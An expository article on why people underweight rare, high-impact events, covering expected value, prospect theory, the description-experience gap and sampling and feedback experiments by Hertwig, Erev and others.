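# Underweighting of rare, high-impact events in human decisions

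## What it means to underweight a rare event

People underweight a rare event when they act as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists and economists study this pattern mostly with small gambles for money, and they find it mainly among people who learned about a gamble by watching its payoffs over many rounds. People who read the odds beforehand tend to overweight the unlikely outcome instead. The pattern has drawn interest outside the laboratory because floods, pandemics and market crashes are also rare, and most people's experience of them consists of long stretches in which nothing happened.

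### Expected value and the rare-loss gamble

Nobody can call a weight too small without some idea of the right one. The usual yardstick is expected value, the average that a gamble would pay over a very long run of plays. To compute it, multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of money in outcome $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability of that outcome. The idea of expected value grew out of letters about gambling problems that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in the mid-1600s. Mathematicians of the time equated rational choice with choosing the option with the higher expected value.

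Now take a choice between 0 for sure and a gamble that gains 1 with probability .9 and loses 10 with probability .1. Call it the rare-loss gamble. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, calls it the "disaster problem". Its expected value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-10) = 0.9 - 1 = -0.1$$

so the sure 0 is better on average. The difference is small, about ten units over a hundred plays, and it is easy to miss, because nine plays out of ten bring a gain.

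People can reasonably judge a gamble by standards other than expected value. Most people will pay only a modest sum for a gamble whose expected value is infinite (the St. Petersburg paradox). Daniel Bernoulli explained this by supposing that each extra unit of money is worth a little less to a person than the one before. If so, the rare-loss gamble is even less attractive, because losing 10 hurts more than ten gains of 1 help. The sure 0 is therefore the better choice for anyone who does not enjoy risk.

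### Decision weights

People's choices may depart from expected value because of how they value money, how they treat probabilities, or both. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, allows for unusual treatment of probabilities. In this theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which need not equal the outcome's probability. Researchers infer the weight from people's choices, as the number that would have to replace the probability to explain those choices. A person overweights an outcome if its weight exceeds its probability, and underweights it if the weight is lower.

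One of Kahneman and Tversky's problems shows how to infer a weight from people's choices. They asked people to make a single hypothetical choice between a sure loss of 5 and a 1-in-1000 chance of losing 5000. The expected loss is 5 either way. By Erev's rounded figure, 20% took the gamble and the rest chose the sure loss. A person who counted money at face value and gave the big loss a weight of exactly .001 would have no preference, so preferring the sure loss implies a weight above .001. If, as prospect theory assumes, each further unit lost hurts less than the one before, the weight must be higher still, because losing 5000 is then less than a thousand times as bad as losing 5.

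Prelec explains in *The Probability Weighting Function* that overweighting of this sort makes lottery tickets more attractive and rare accidents more frightening. The same person can then sensibly, by their own standards, buy both a lottery ticket, which adds risk, and an insurance policy, which reduces it.

The same arithmetic run on the rare-loss gamble gives a threshold. Suppose a person counts money at face value and has weights that add up to 1. With a weight of $w$ on the loss, the gamble is worth

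$$(1 - w) \times 1 - 10w = 1 - 11w$$

which is above 0 whenever $w$ is below 1/11, or about .09. The true probability is .10. So a very slight underweighting is enough to tip the choice, and a person who ignores the loss completely sees a free gain of 1. This makes the gamble a good test of the direction of the error and a poor test of its size, since a person with a weight of .08 and a person with a weight of zero will both take it.

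A decision weight is different from a belief about probability. A driver can state the yearly risk of a serious crash correctly and still drive as if it could not happen. When asked, people tend to overstate the chances of rare events such as food poisoning. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, add that people who have just watched a gamble's outcomes usually estimate the frequency of the rare one at about what they saw, or a little higher. Stating too high a probability is called overestimation, and a person can overestimate a risk and underweight it at the same time.

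The other is that researchers measure underweighting against the true probability, not against what a person happened to see, as Hertwig and Wulff (2021) point out in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*. Someone who watches five plays of the rare-loss gamble has a 59% chance of seeing no loss at all. If they see none and then take the gamble, the choice counts as underweighting, even though they may have reasoned well from what they saw. Researchers have long disputed how much of the laboratory effect comes from this kind of bad luck and how much from a failure to heed what people did see.

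### Description and experience

The 1-in-1000 problem gave people every outcome and its probability in writing. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) call this kind of choice a decision from description. People can also make such decisions using weather forecasts, drug-package inserts and mutual-fund brochures. But most choices, such as whether to cross a busy street or put off backing up a hard drive, come with no such summary, so people have to rely on past outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues call these decisions from experience. To study them, they had students press unlabelled buttons and see the outcomes before choosing.

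Researchers studying risky choice had almost entirely neglected decisions based on experience. In a review from the same year, Elke Weber and colleagues collected 226 earlier choices between a two-outcome gamble and a sure thing of equal expected value, and in all 226 the participants had read a description of the options. So the evidence for overweighting rare events came from people whom researchers had told the exact odds.

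Changing the source of the information can reverse the choice. Erev reports a paid experiment with a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 against a sure loss of 1. On reading the odds, 51% chose the sure loss, a nearly even split, compared with 80% in the hypothetical 1-in-1000 problem. After five rounds in which they also saw what each option paid, participants took the gamble 65% of the time. Hertwig and Erev call the difference between choices from description and choices from experience the description-experience gap.

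In ordinary life, the gap might appear when parents and doctors consider a vaccine. Parents who look up the shot against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor can read the same figures but has also vaccinated many children, and few doctors have seen either reaction. If reading raises the weight of a rare outcome and experience lowers it, parent and doctor may disagree even if both have the facts right. Hertwig and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since their data come from students pressing buttons in an experiment.

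The division between description and experience is also less clear in life than in an experiment. A patient starting a course of opioids has only the leaflet to go on, but after some months also has a great deal of experience, which may not agree with the leaflet. Hertwig and Erev therefore treat description and experience as the two ends of a scale of uncertainty. At one end a person knows the exact probability, as with a fair die, and at the other they have only a tally of past results.

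### Reckless with losses, cautious with gains

A person might take the rare-loss gamble simply because they like risk. Ruling this out requires also offering them the gamble's mirror image, which loses 1 with probability .9 and gains 10 with probability .1. Its expected value is +0.1, which is better than the sure 0. A person who likes risk will take both gambles. A person who underweights rare outcomes will take the bad gamble, because it usually wins, and refuse the good one, because it usually loses.

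Teodorescu and Erev (2013), in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, ran this comparison with 20 students. Each student saw a grid of 144 unmarked keys and pressed one key at a time, 100 times in each of two games. In one game, the first press of any key played the rare-loss gamble, with payoffs in shekels; in the other, it played the mirror image. Pressing a key again always paid 0. The students had to discover all of this for themselves. The best policy is to avoid new keys in the first game and press only new keys in the second. In the last 20 presses, the students tried new keys 69% of the time in the rare-loss game and 31% of the time in the rare-gain game. Fifteen of the 20 explored more in the rare-loss game, and two did the reverse.

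Carelessness alone cannot produce this result, because random pressing would pull both rates towards the middle but not reverse their order. The experiment was small, and the students could win or lose at most 11 shekels, but *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023) reports the same reversal with a rare outcome of 40. Participants took the gamble 24.4% of the time when the 40 was a gain and 79.1% of the time when it was a loss.

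Underweighting a rare loss makes people reckless, as when a householder lets flood insurance lapse after some dry years, while underweighting a rare gain makes them too cautious. Teodorescu and Erev link this caution to an older argument by Daniel Levinthal and James March that organisations underinvest in research when most of their past attempts have failed.

### How rare is rare

Hertwig and colleagues defined a rare event, "somewhat arbitrarily", as one with a probability of .20 or less, and later researchers have mostly kept to this convention. The rarest outcome in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had a probability of .025. Events in this range are about as rare as rolling a six or, at the extreme, a double six.

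Disasters are much rarer than the loss in the rare-loss gamble. A seizure after vaccination, at 1 in 14,000, is 1,400 times less likely. Still, researchers have published the rate of these seizures, and much the same is true of floods and earthquakes in places with long records, so these risks are known even if few people have experienced them.

A black swan is a different concept, which Nassim Taleb popularized in *The Black Swan* (2007). The book's prologue gives such an event three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. Taleb adds that the label depends on the observer, since the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

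Vermeulen (2025), in *The black swan paradox*, finds this definition circular. Taleb said Covid-19 was not a black swan because it was "wholly predictable", yet one of his own criteria is that a black swan looks predictable afterwards. Vermeulen also doubts that September 11 was so far outside expectation, since hijackers in 1994 had meant to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower, and proposes a range of "grey swans" instead. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) avoids much of the difficulty with a stricter test, defining a black swan as an event missing from the decision maker's list of things that could happen and therefore never assigned a probability. Whether someone had listed an event can be checked at least partly against dated documents, which hindsight cannot change.

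Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that catastrophes can also happen in a stable world, when people misperceive how likely an event is and how much it would harm them. They give the example of Lehman Brothers, which collapsed within 72 hours in 2008 although, by their account, only investors' perception of the bank had changed.

Writers on the subject readily switch between these kinds of event. Hertwig and Erev open their review with black swans and the 2008 financial crisis, ask why the world was so badly prepared, and then present laboratory gambles whose rare outcome has a probability of .1 or less. But they describe the crisis as a series of events that people had "thought of as extremely unlikely", which means that people had already considered those events.

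Laboratory gambles are far removed from known disasters. In 100 rounds of the rare-loss gamble, the loss occurs about ten times, so participants are underweighting something they have experienced repeatedly. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has roughly a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 100 rounds, and one with a probability of 1 in 14,000 has a chance of about 0.7%. Most householders have never experienced the flood and know of it only through maps, news and warnings. These are forms of description, which in the laboratory increases the weight people give to rare events. Hertwig and Wulff put the description-experience gap at 13.3 percentage points for probabilities of 5% and lower, so the effect does persist near the bottom of the laboratory's range. But that figure is not a safe basis for guessing how people weigh a 1 in 14,000 chance of losing a house instead of a few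 shekels.

Underweighting is also harder to identify outside the laboratory, where no experimenter sets the probability and its true value is often unknown. Hertwig and Wulff describe a visitor to Seoul who learned by phone one morning that North Korea had launched a missile, while the other guests at the hotel carried on with breakfast. North Korea had carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. The guests may have underweighted the chance of war or judged it about right, but nobody can tell which without knowing the true probability.

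Under the strict definition of a black swan, a person cannot give the event too little weight, because they have never thought of it. Something slightly similar happens in decisions from experience. In one of Hertwig and colleagues' problems, 18 of 25 students stopped drawing before the rare prize had appeared, and so chose without knowing that it existed. Unlike a black swan, though, the prize was known to the experimenters, and the students could have found it by drawing a few more times.

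## Experiments in which people sample outcomes and then choose once

The students who never saw the rare prize were in an experiment that separated learning about the options from earning money. A year earlier, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had published an experiment in which people underweighted rare outcomes. But their participants differed from people who read odds, because they learned from experience and chose 400 times for pay instead of once. Either difference could have produced the underweighting, so Hertwig and colleagues removed the repetition by letting people draw outcomes for free and then make a single paid choice. Researchers call this design the sampling paradigm, and most experiments on the description-experience gap have used it.

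### Six problems and two ways of learning about them

Hertwig and colleagues recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between two options in each of several problems. Half read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the option behind that button. They could click in any order and as often as they liked until they felt confident enough to choose. Each student worked on three of the six problems. At the end, the students played out their chosen options for 2 cents a point, on top of $4.50 for turning up.

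The two right-hand columns give the share of students who picked the option with the higher expected value. Any unlisted probability is the chance of getting 0.

| Problem | Higher expected value | Lower expected value | Rare outcome | After reading | After drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 with probability .8 | 3 for sure | 0 (.2) | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 4 with probability .2 | 3 with probability .25 | 4 (.2) | 64% | 44% |
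| 3 | −3 for sure | −32 with probability .1 | −32 (.1) | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | −3 for sure | −4 with probability .8 | 0 (.2) | 28% | 56% |
| 5 | 32 with probability .1 | 3 for sure | 32 (.1) | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 32 with probability .025 | 3 with probability .25 | 32 (.025) | 64% | 12% |

The gap between the columns averages 36 percentage points and is small enough to be due to chance only in problem 2. Drawing led more people to choose the option with the higher expected value in problems 1 and 4 and fewer in the other four, and underweighting predicts the direction in all six. In problem 1, the rare outcome is the gamble's zero, so a person who neglects it takes the gamble, which has the higher expected value. In problem 6, the rare outcome is the prize of 32, which is the only reason to take that option, so a person who neglects it goes for the 3 points instead.

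Problem 3 is the closest to the rare-loss gamble. After reading the odds, 36% of the students risked a loss of 32 to avoid a sure loss of 3, compared with 72% after sampling outcomes.

The percentages in the drawing group also correlated closely (.93) with those Barron and Erev had found when people chose repeatedly between the same options for pay. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that experience, not repetition, lowers the weight of a rare outcome. They noted a parallel in other animals, which can decide only from experience. Foraging bumblebees also "underperceive rare events", according to a 1991 study by Leslie Real, who attributed this partly to the bees' short memory for past visits.

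### What a small sample does to a rare outcome

The students drew a median of only 15 times per problem before choosing, or about seven times from each button. More than half finished with one button before trying the other. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that one reason they stopped there is that people can hold roughly seven items in short-term memory.

A rare outcome can easily fail to turn up in so few draws. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it exactly $k$ times in $n$ draws is

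$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Hertwig and colleagues considered 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from an option whose rare outcome has a probability of .1, so the expected count is two per person. By the binomial formula, 285 people would see the outcome exactly twice, 323 would see it more often, and 392 would see it once or never. More people would therefore see it too seldom than too often.

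The average count across all 1,000 people is unbiased, at exactly two, because the few who see the outcome four or five times make up for the many who see it once or never. But each person chooses once, from one sample, so the group's choices lean towards what the larger number of people saw.

Smaller samples tend to exaggerate the difference between options. Of people who draw seven times from the rare-loss gamble, 48% see no loss and an average gain of 1 per play. Everyone else sees at least one loss and an average of −0.57 or worse. Both averages are further from zero than the gamble's true average of −0.1, so every sample makes the choice look easier than it is. *Experience and rationality under risk* makes a related point about five draws, which can show frequencies only in steps of .2. Anyone who sees a 5% outcome once in five draws has seen it at four times its true rate.

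In the experiment, 78% of the samples contained the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, and people's choices followed what they had seen. When the rare outcome was good, 23% of the people who had seen it less often than expected chose the option that offered it, compared with 58% of the others. When it was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the option with that outcome, compared with 50% of the others. In problem 3, all 12 students who had seen fewer large losses than expected took the gamble, as did 6 of the other 13. These are small numbers, and the students decided for themselves how many draws to take, but the pattern is about as clear as one could expect from 25 people per problem.

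Hertwig and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the skew in the formula above, though the skew seems too mild to explain all of it. In problems 1 and 4, where the rare outcome was a zero with probability .2, 49 out of 50 students saw it less often than expected. By the same formula, anyone who draws more than once has at least a one-in-three chance of seeing such an outcome as often as expected or more. Something besides luck probably shaped those samples, and how people decide when to stop drawing is an obvious candidate.

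### The meta-analysis of 2018

With 25 students per problem, the sizes of these gaps could only be estimated imprecisely. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled the raw data of 28 articles that had used the sampling paradigm. The resulting 80 data sets contained 45,239 choices from experience, made by 4,400 people, and 31,353 choices from description, made by 2,208 people.

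Wulff and colleagues measured the gap between description and experience in two ways. The first, used in the 2004 experiment, counts how often people choose as someone who neglects the rare outcome would, then subtracts the rate for description from the rate for experience. This gave a gap of 9.7 percentage points. The second uses the 1992 version of prospect theory, with the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from described gambles. Those values overweight rare outcomes, so the theory should predict choices less well when people draw outcomes, if drawing leads them to give rare outcomes less weight. Its predictions were 13.4 points less accurate for those choices. The two methods make the same prediction for only 67% of choices, so it is somewhat reassuring that their results roughly agree. Wulff and colleagues also found slight signs that journals had favoured positive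 results, but correcting for this did not change their conclusion.

Both figures are far below the 36 points found in 2004, and the kind of problem explains only a small part of the difference. When one option was a sure thing, the gap was about 20 points by either method, compared with an average of 36 for the four such problems in 2004. When both options were risky, the gap was 7.5 points by the prospect-theory method and only 2.1 by the direct count, which is hard to tell from zero. Only 28% of the choices in the pool included a sure thing, so the overall averages mostly reflect choices between two risky options.

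A sure thing may matter so much because, as Wulff and colleagues point out, two risky options often both contain a rare outcome, and neglecting both can cancel out. In Problem 2, the 4 points have a probability of .2 and the 3 points a probability of .25, so a person who underweights unlikely prizes undervalues both options. In 40% of the choices between two risky options, a person who underweights rare outcomes and a person who overweights them would pick the same option, so no gap could have appeared. Among choices with a sure thing, the share was 13%. Two studies also supplied more than half of all the choices between risky options, so the low figure for those choices depends heavily on the problems that two research teams wrote.

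Insurance is the kind of problem where the gap is large, because a householder compares a known premium with a small chance of a large loss. The sampling experiments give little reason to expect a gap when someone chooses between two towns that both flood occasionally.

When one option was a sure thing, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became less likely, from about 17 points when its probability was above .15 to about 24 when it was lower. The gap shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems in a session.

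In the pooled data, people drew more samples than Hertwig and colleagues' students had, but still not many. The median was 20 draws for the two options together, 14 when one was a sure thing and 22 when both were risky. When people decided for themselves when to stop, they chose without having seen one of the possible outcomes in 36% of trials, and the unseen outcome was typically the rare one. The frequencies that people saw matched the true probabilities in 1% of trials.

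People took one or two more draws when losses were possible, and fewer in the later problems of a session. Wulff and colleagues list experiments by other researchers in which the number of draws changed much more. In one, people who had to compete with someone else for the better option typically drew once, while people without a rival drew 18 times.

Small samples exaggerate the differences between options, so the option that looks better usually looks much better. Wulff and colleagues found that the averages people had seen for the two options differed by about 40%, while the true expected values differed by 19%. A person who has drawn seven times from each button may therefore stop because the answer seems obvious.

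### Is the gap only sampling error?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the underweighting Hertwig and colleagues reported came from small samples rather than from how people weigh rare events. They illustrated this with problem 6. If 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 82 will see only zeros from the option that can pay 32, and about 10 will see only zeros from the option that can pay 3. To about 73 people, the choice will therefore appear to be between nothing and a chance of 3 points. Choosing the 3 points is sensible given what they saw, but the experimenter, who knows about the 32, records it as underweighting.

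Fox and Hadar listed three things that might go wrong when people sample a gamble and then choose. The sample may misrepresent the gamble, people may misjudge the frequencies in their sample, or they may judge the frequencies correctly and still give the rare outcome too little weight. Prospect theory concerns the weight people give to outcomes, so only the third would contradict it.

Fox and Hadar took the raw data from Hertwig and colleagues' 2004 study and counted how many choices agreed with prospect theory. Among students who had read the odds, 63% did. Among students who had drawn outcomes, only 27% did when the calculation used the true probabilities, but 69% did when it used the frequencies each student had actually seen. Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University, who also estimated the probabilities. The estimates were close to what the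 students had seen, with a median correlation of .97, and prospect theory applied to those estimates fitted 63% of the choices. Fox and Hadar concluded that the reversal in how the two groups weighted rare events was due almost entirely to sampling error, and that Hertwig and colleagues' call for two separate theories of risky choice was premature.

The argument about problem 6 is sound, and it must account for much of the 2004 result. The 69% is weaker evidence. Prospect theory did best in problem 5, where it fitted 84% of the choices, but 18 of the 25 students there never saw the prize. Those 18 had seen one button pay 0 every time and the other pay 3 every time. Any theory predicts that they will choose the 3, including one in which people always neglect rare outcomes. In problems 1 and 4, prospect theory fitted only 56% and 52% of the choices, worse than it had done for people who read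 the odds. Fox and Hadar showed that sampling error was large, but their figures can hardly show that people who do see a rare outcome overweight it.

A better test removes the sampling error and checks whether underweighting remains. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recruited 121 students in the Boston area and used 13 choices with stated odds to find how large a likely prize each student valued as much as an unlikely one. For example, a student might be indifferent between a 10% chance of $40 and a 90% chance of $5. Barron and Ursino then cut the likely prize by 2 cents and offered the student the same pair again. Some students read the odds again. The others drew all 100 balls from each of two boxes, one at a time, and most kept a tally with the pencil and paper provided. The computer then refilled the boxes, and the student chose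 one for a single paid draw.

Everyone in this group had a representative sample, but 38% chose the unlikely prize, compared with 56% of those who had read the odds. The difference was similar when the prize's probability was .1 (35% against 52%) and when it was .2 (40% against 59%).

Barron and Ursino acknowledge a weakness in this design. The students set their points of indifference by reading odds, so only the readers made their final choice in a familiar format. The comparison also shows only that drawing gave the unlikely prize less weight than reading did. If reading had led students to overweight the $40, they would have asked for a likely prize above $4.44, the amount that gives the two gambles the same expected value. Someone who then drew all the balls and weighted every outcome properly would prefer the likely prize, as would someone who underweighted the unlikely one, so the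 data could not distinguish them.

Wulff and colleagues collected results from other researchers who had tried to remove sampling error in different ways. Some made everyone draw 100 times, some fixed the sequence so that the frequencies came out right, and others wrote down exactly what one person had drawn and gave this to a second person as a description. The remaining gaps ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and averaged 14.8. One team got gaps of 26.1 and 4.1 points in two experiments that used the same method. The written-down samples gave some of the smallest gaps, 4.8 and 10 points, but this method tends to produce small gaps because a person who reads "0 for certain or 3 for certain" will choose just as the person who drew those outcomes did.

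Wulff and colleagues avoided such interventions by searching their pool for people whose samples happened to be accurate. They found 3,681 trials in which the frequency of the nonzero outcome was within a tenth of its true probability (9% to 11% for a 10% outcome, for example). Only six problems had enough of these trials to analyse individually, with at least 40 each, and a gap in the usual direction appeared in five of them.

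The filter lets some sampling error through. When the nonzero outcome has a probability of .8, as in problem 1, a sample counts as accurate if that outcome makes up 72% to 88% of the draws, so the rare zero may have turned up only 12% of the time instead of 20%. The filter also selects people who sampled more than most when the nonzero outcome is the rare one, with a probability of .1, because a sample then needs at least ten draws to pass.

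Neither flaw seems large enough to explain all of the remaining gap, especially since Barron and Ursino found a gap even without sampling error. Fox and Hadar therefore identified the largest cause of the 2004 result, but they were wrong that it was nearly the only one. Because the remaining gap is a difference between two groups, it may mean that people who draw outcomes underweight the rare ones, or that they weight them about correctly while people who read odds overweight them. Wulff and colleagues say that their matched trials fit either reading, and researchers who have fitted weighting functions to such choices have reached conflicting results.

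Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2021), in *The description-experience gap*, pooled experiments again, with the emphasis on repeated paid choices, and got results similar to those of Wulff and colleagues. They conclude that the gap is "irreducible" because sampling bias is part of the task itself. That does not follow, because a gap that came entirely from biased samples could be explained by them. Sampling error still matters, because people who have never seen a rare event may need different information from people who have seen one and dismissed it. Householders in both groups may go without flood insurance, but a flood map could tell the first group something new, while the second already knows about floods.

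### Why the latest draws seem to count most

Hertwig and colleagues had offered another explanation besides small samples, a recency effect, in which people give more weight to their latest draws. They split each student's draws from an option into an earlier and a later half. The earlier half predicted 59% of the choices and the later half 75%. If people rely more on their latest draws, a rare outcome will lose weight even in a long sample, because it probably did not occur recently.

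Later experiments gave mixed results on whether recent draws influence choices more than earlier ones. Of the 21 results that Wulff and colleagues gathered, ten showed this recency effect, nine showed no effect of order, and two showed that earlier draws mattered more. The likely reason, which they found in their own data, is that the experiments differed in who decided when to stop sampling. When people could stop at will, later draws predicted the choice better than earlier ones by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on how the sample was divided. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the difference was practically zero.

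Forgetting cannot easily explain this, because the fixed samples were longer on average and should have led to more forgetting and a stronger recency effect. The idea that people keep a running impression of each option and adjust it after every draw does not explain it either, because they would do that no matter who set the number of draws.

Wulff and colleagues favour an explanation they call optional stopping, in which what a person has just seen affects whether they keep drawing. Suppose someone draws from the rare-loss gamble, sees four gains and then the loss of 10, stops there, and turns the gamble down. The later draws predict that refusal and the earlier ones do not, even though the person remembers all five perfectly. The same happens when someone stops as soon as one option looks clearly better, because the final draws are what made it look that way.

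They tested the idea by simulating 10,000 people under each of two stopping rules on the six problems from 2004. Under one rule, a simulated person became more likely to stop as the difference between the two options' averages grew. Under the other, the person tended to keep drawing until they had seen as many different outcomes as they expected to exist. Neither rule involved forgetting, and both produced recency effects about as large as those found in real people.

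The simulation shows only that optional stopping could be the cause. Another possible explanation comes from Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, who argued in 1992 that people who must evaluate something step by step give more weight to the latest evidence. People who decide after each draw whether to take another have to evaluate this way, while people with 100 compulsory draws can wait until the end to form a view. Wulff and colleagues find neither explanation fully satisfying. They also note that optional stopping alone cannot produce underweighting of rare events, so it does not account for the gap that remains in the matched trials.

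### Stakes, rarity and free draws

The stakes in these experiments are small. In 2004 the worst possible result of a single choice was a loss of 32 points, or 64 cents. Higher stakes do make people sample more. In one of the experiments on Wulff and colleagues' list, Robin Hau and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, and the typical number of draws rose from 11 to 33, but the gap was still 13 percentage points. Across the whole pool, tying people's pay to their choices also made no difference to the gap. A few dollars more would therefore probably change how long people sample and have less effect on how they weigh what they find. Laboratories cannot test whether this holds for a loss that would ruin someone.

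The events in these experiments are not very rare, and the design would become uninformative at probabilities well above those of most disasters. If people drew 20 times from an option with a 1-in-1,000 outcome, only about 2% of them would see it. The rest would choose without knowing about it, so any underweighting would reflect only sampling error. The experiment could not test the more interesting possibility that people give too little weight to rare outcomes they have seen.

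In most dangerous situations, people cannot sample outcomes without consequences. Nobody can try out a flood plain 15 times without risk before buying a house there, and people who learn by living somewhere suffer any losses along the way. The sampling paradigm deliberately removes these consequences to study learning by itself, so it cannot show how a painful loss changes what a person is willing to try next.

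The blank buttons are also artificial because they give no hint of which outcomes exist. A shopper looking at a product's ratings can see that there are a few one-star reviews and go straight to them. Cao and Scheibehenne (2025), in *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, ran a similar task online, with 145 people in the final analysis. Each person saw a bar chart of star ratings and estimated the average score after opening 10 or 20 reviews, choosing which bar to draw from. The rarest rating made up about 1% of the total, but people used 11% to 12% of their draws on it. They corrected for this only in part, and their estimates missed the true average by about 9%. Because they were estimating an average rather than choosing between risks, the result shows how people search but not how much weight they give rare outcomes when they choose. It does suggest that people who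 draw blindly miss rare outcomes partly because they don't know where to look for them.

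## Experiments with repeated choices and feedback

In the feedback paradigm, people choose between the same options many times, see an outcome after every choice, and gain or lose money by it. Learning about the options can therefore cost them money, unlike in the sampling paradigm, where draws are free.

### Hundreds of paid choices

In *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions*, Barron and Erev (2003) gave people two unmarked buttons and told them nothing about the payoffs. Each press produced a payoff that counted towards their pay. They saw this payoff immediately but not what the other button would have paid, which researchers call partial feedback. Sessions lasted 200 or 400 rounds, depending on the problem.

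In one problem, one button always paid 3 and the other paid 4 with probability .8 and otherwise 0. Over the last 100 rounds, people chose the gamble 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky put the same choice to people in writing, with payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000, only 20% took the gamble. The difference reversed when the payoffs were losses. People who learned by pressing buttons risked a loss of 4 to avoid a sure loss of 3 in 40% of rounds, while 92% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took the equivalent risk.

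Underweighting explains both button results, as well as the results for the same two choices in Hertwig and colleagues' 2004 experiment. A person who neglects the rare outcome of 0 takes the gamble when it involves gains and refuses it when it involves losses.

The contrast between 63% and 20% probably overstates the effect of experience, though. Kahneman and Tversky's question was hypothetical, and people can be careless with imaginary money. Erev, Ert and colleagues (2017), in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, used only real payoffs after a pilot study with hypothetical ones. In that pilot, more than 30% of participants preferred a gamble with a .9 chance of gaining 1 and a .1 chance of losing 1,000 to getting 0 for sure. In the 2004 experiment, where the stakes were small but real, 36% of the students who read the odds chose the gamble on 4.

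Repetition also gives people a good reason to take that gamble. Someone who gambled in all 200 rounds would have about a 95% chance of earning more than the 600 that the safe button pays in total, because luck largely averages out. A cautious person who weighted every outcome correctly might therefore refuse to gamble for a single round but agree to gamble for 200.

When one button paid 32 with probability .1 and nothing otherwise, and another paid a sure 3, people chose the gamble 32% of the time. When the same amounts were losses, they chose it 61% of the time. The gamble averages 3.2, so in the long run it is the better choice for gains and the worse one for losses. In both cases, people mostly chose the button that was worse on average but gave the better result in nine rounds out of ten.

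These results also answer much of Fox and Hadar's objection that people underweight rare outcomes because their samples contain too few of them. A person who pressed the button with the rare loss in 61% of 400 rounds would incur the loss of 32 about 24 times, and about 95% of such people would incur it between 15 and 33 times. Even with this much experience of the loss, people still chose that button more than half the time in the last 100 rounds. Free sampling rarely provides such evidence because people who can stop when they like draw too few times.

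Underweighting therefore persists over hundreds of rounds, at least for outcomes that occur one time in ten. As in free sampling, most people would still not see much rarer outcomes, since even after 400 rounds about two in three would not have encountered a 1-in-1,000 event.

### Adding experience to a correct description

Barron and Erev's participants learned about the risks only from experience. Most people who live with a risk have also read or heard something about it, and Erev, Ert and colleagues tested how people choose when they have both experience and the correct odds. Erev's example of a choice between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 comes from this experiment.

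In one experiment, 125 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the Technion faced 30 choice problems for 25 rounds each. They could see the possible outcomes and probabilities throughout, but saw no results in the first five rounds of each problem. From the sixth round on, they received full feedback, meaning they saw what both options had paid after every choice. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid each student only for that choice, so good and bad results could not average out across rounds.

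The table below shows how often students chose the gamble in seven of the problems. The figures come from *The Thirty Problems Studied in Experiment 1*, which lists the results in blocks of five rounds. Any probability not listed is the chance of getting 0.

| Sure option | Gamble | Rounds 1–5, no feedback | Rounds 6–10 | Rounds 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 with probability .05 | 48% | 63% | 64% |
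| 1 | 20 with probability .05 | 39% | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 100 with probability .01 | 47% | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 101 with probability .01, otherwise 1 | 55% | 45% | 42% |
| 3 | 4 with probability .8 | 42% | 57% | 65% |
| −3 | −4 with probability .8 | 49% | 46% | 36% |
| 19 | −20 with probability .1, otherwise 20 | 13% | 22% | 21% |

With the rare loss of 20, the students went from an even split to a clear preference for the gamble within five rounds of feedback, and they kept that preference. They had nothing to learn about the gamble from the feedback, because they could see the odds. Most of them also saw nothing unusual, since the chance of avoiding the loss is 77% over five rounds and 36% over all 20 rounds with feedback. Someone who trusts the stated odds should expect such runs without a loss and not change their choice because of them.

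The students had a correct description, but a handful of outcomes still changed their choices. Showing people the right number may therefore not be enough once they have started living with a risk. The change was moderate, about 15 percentage points, and the students still chose the sure loss more than a third of the time.

With feedback, the students gambled more when the rare outcome was bad and less when it was a prize of 20 or 100. In both cases they shifted toward the option that usually pays better. If feedback just made people bolder, perhaps because a gamble is more fun when its result appears, they would not have gambled less when the rare outcome was a prize.

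Practice at choosing does not explain the shift away from overweighting either. In nine problems with a rare outcome, Erev and colleagues found that the share of choices consistent with overweighting it rose slightly over the five rounds without feedback and fell once feedback began. In a separate group of 29 students who had feedback from the start, the share fell right after the first round. Although this group was small, its trend over the first five rounds differed reliably from that of the group without feedback.

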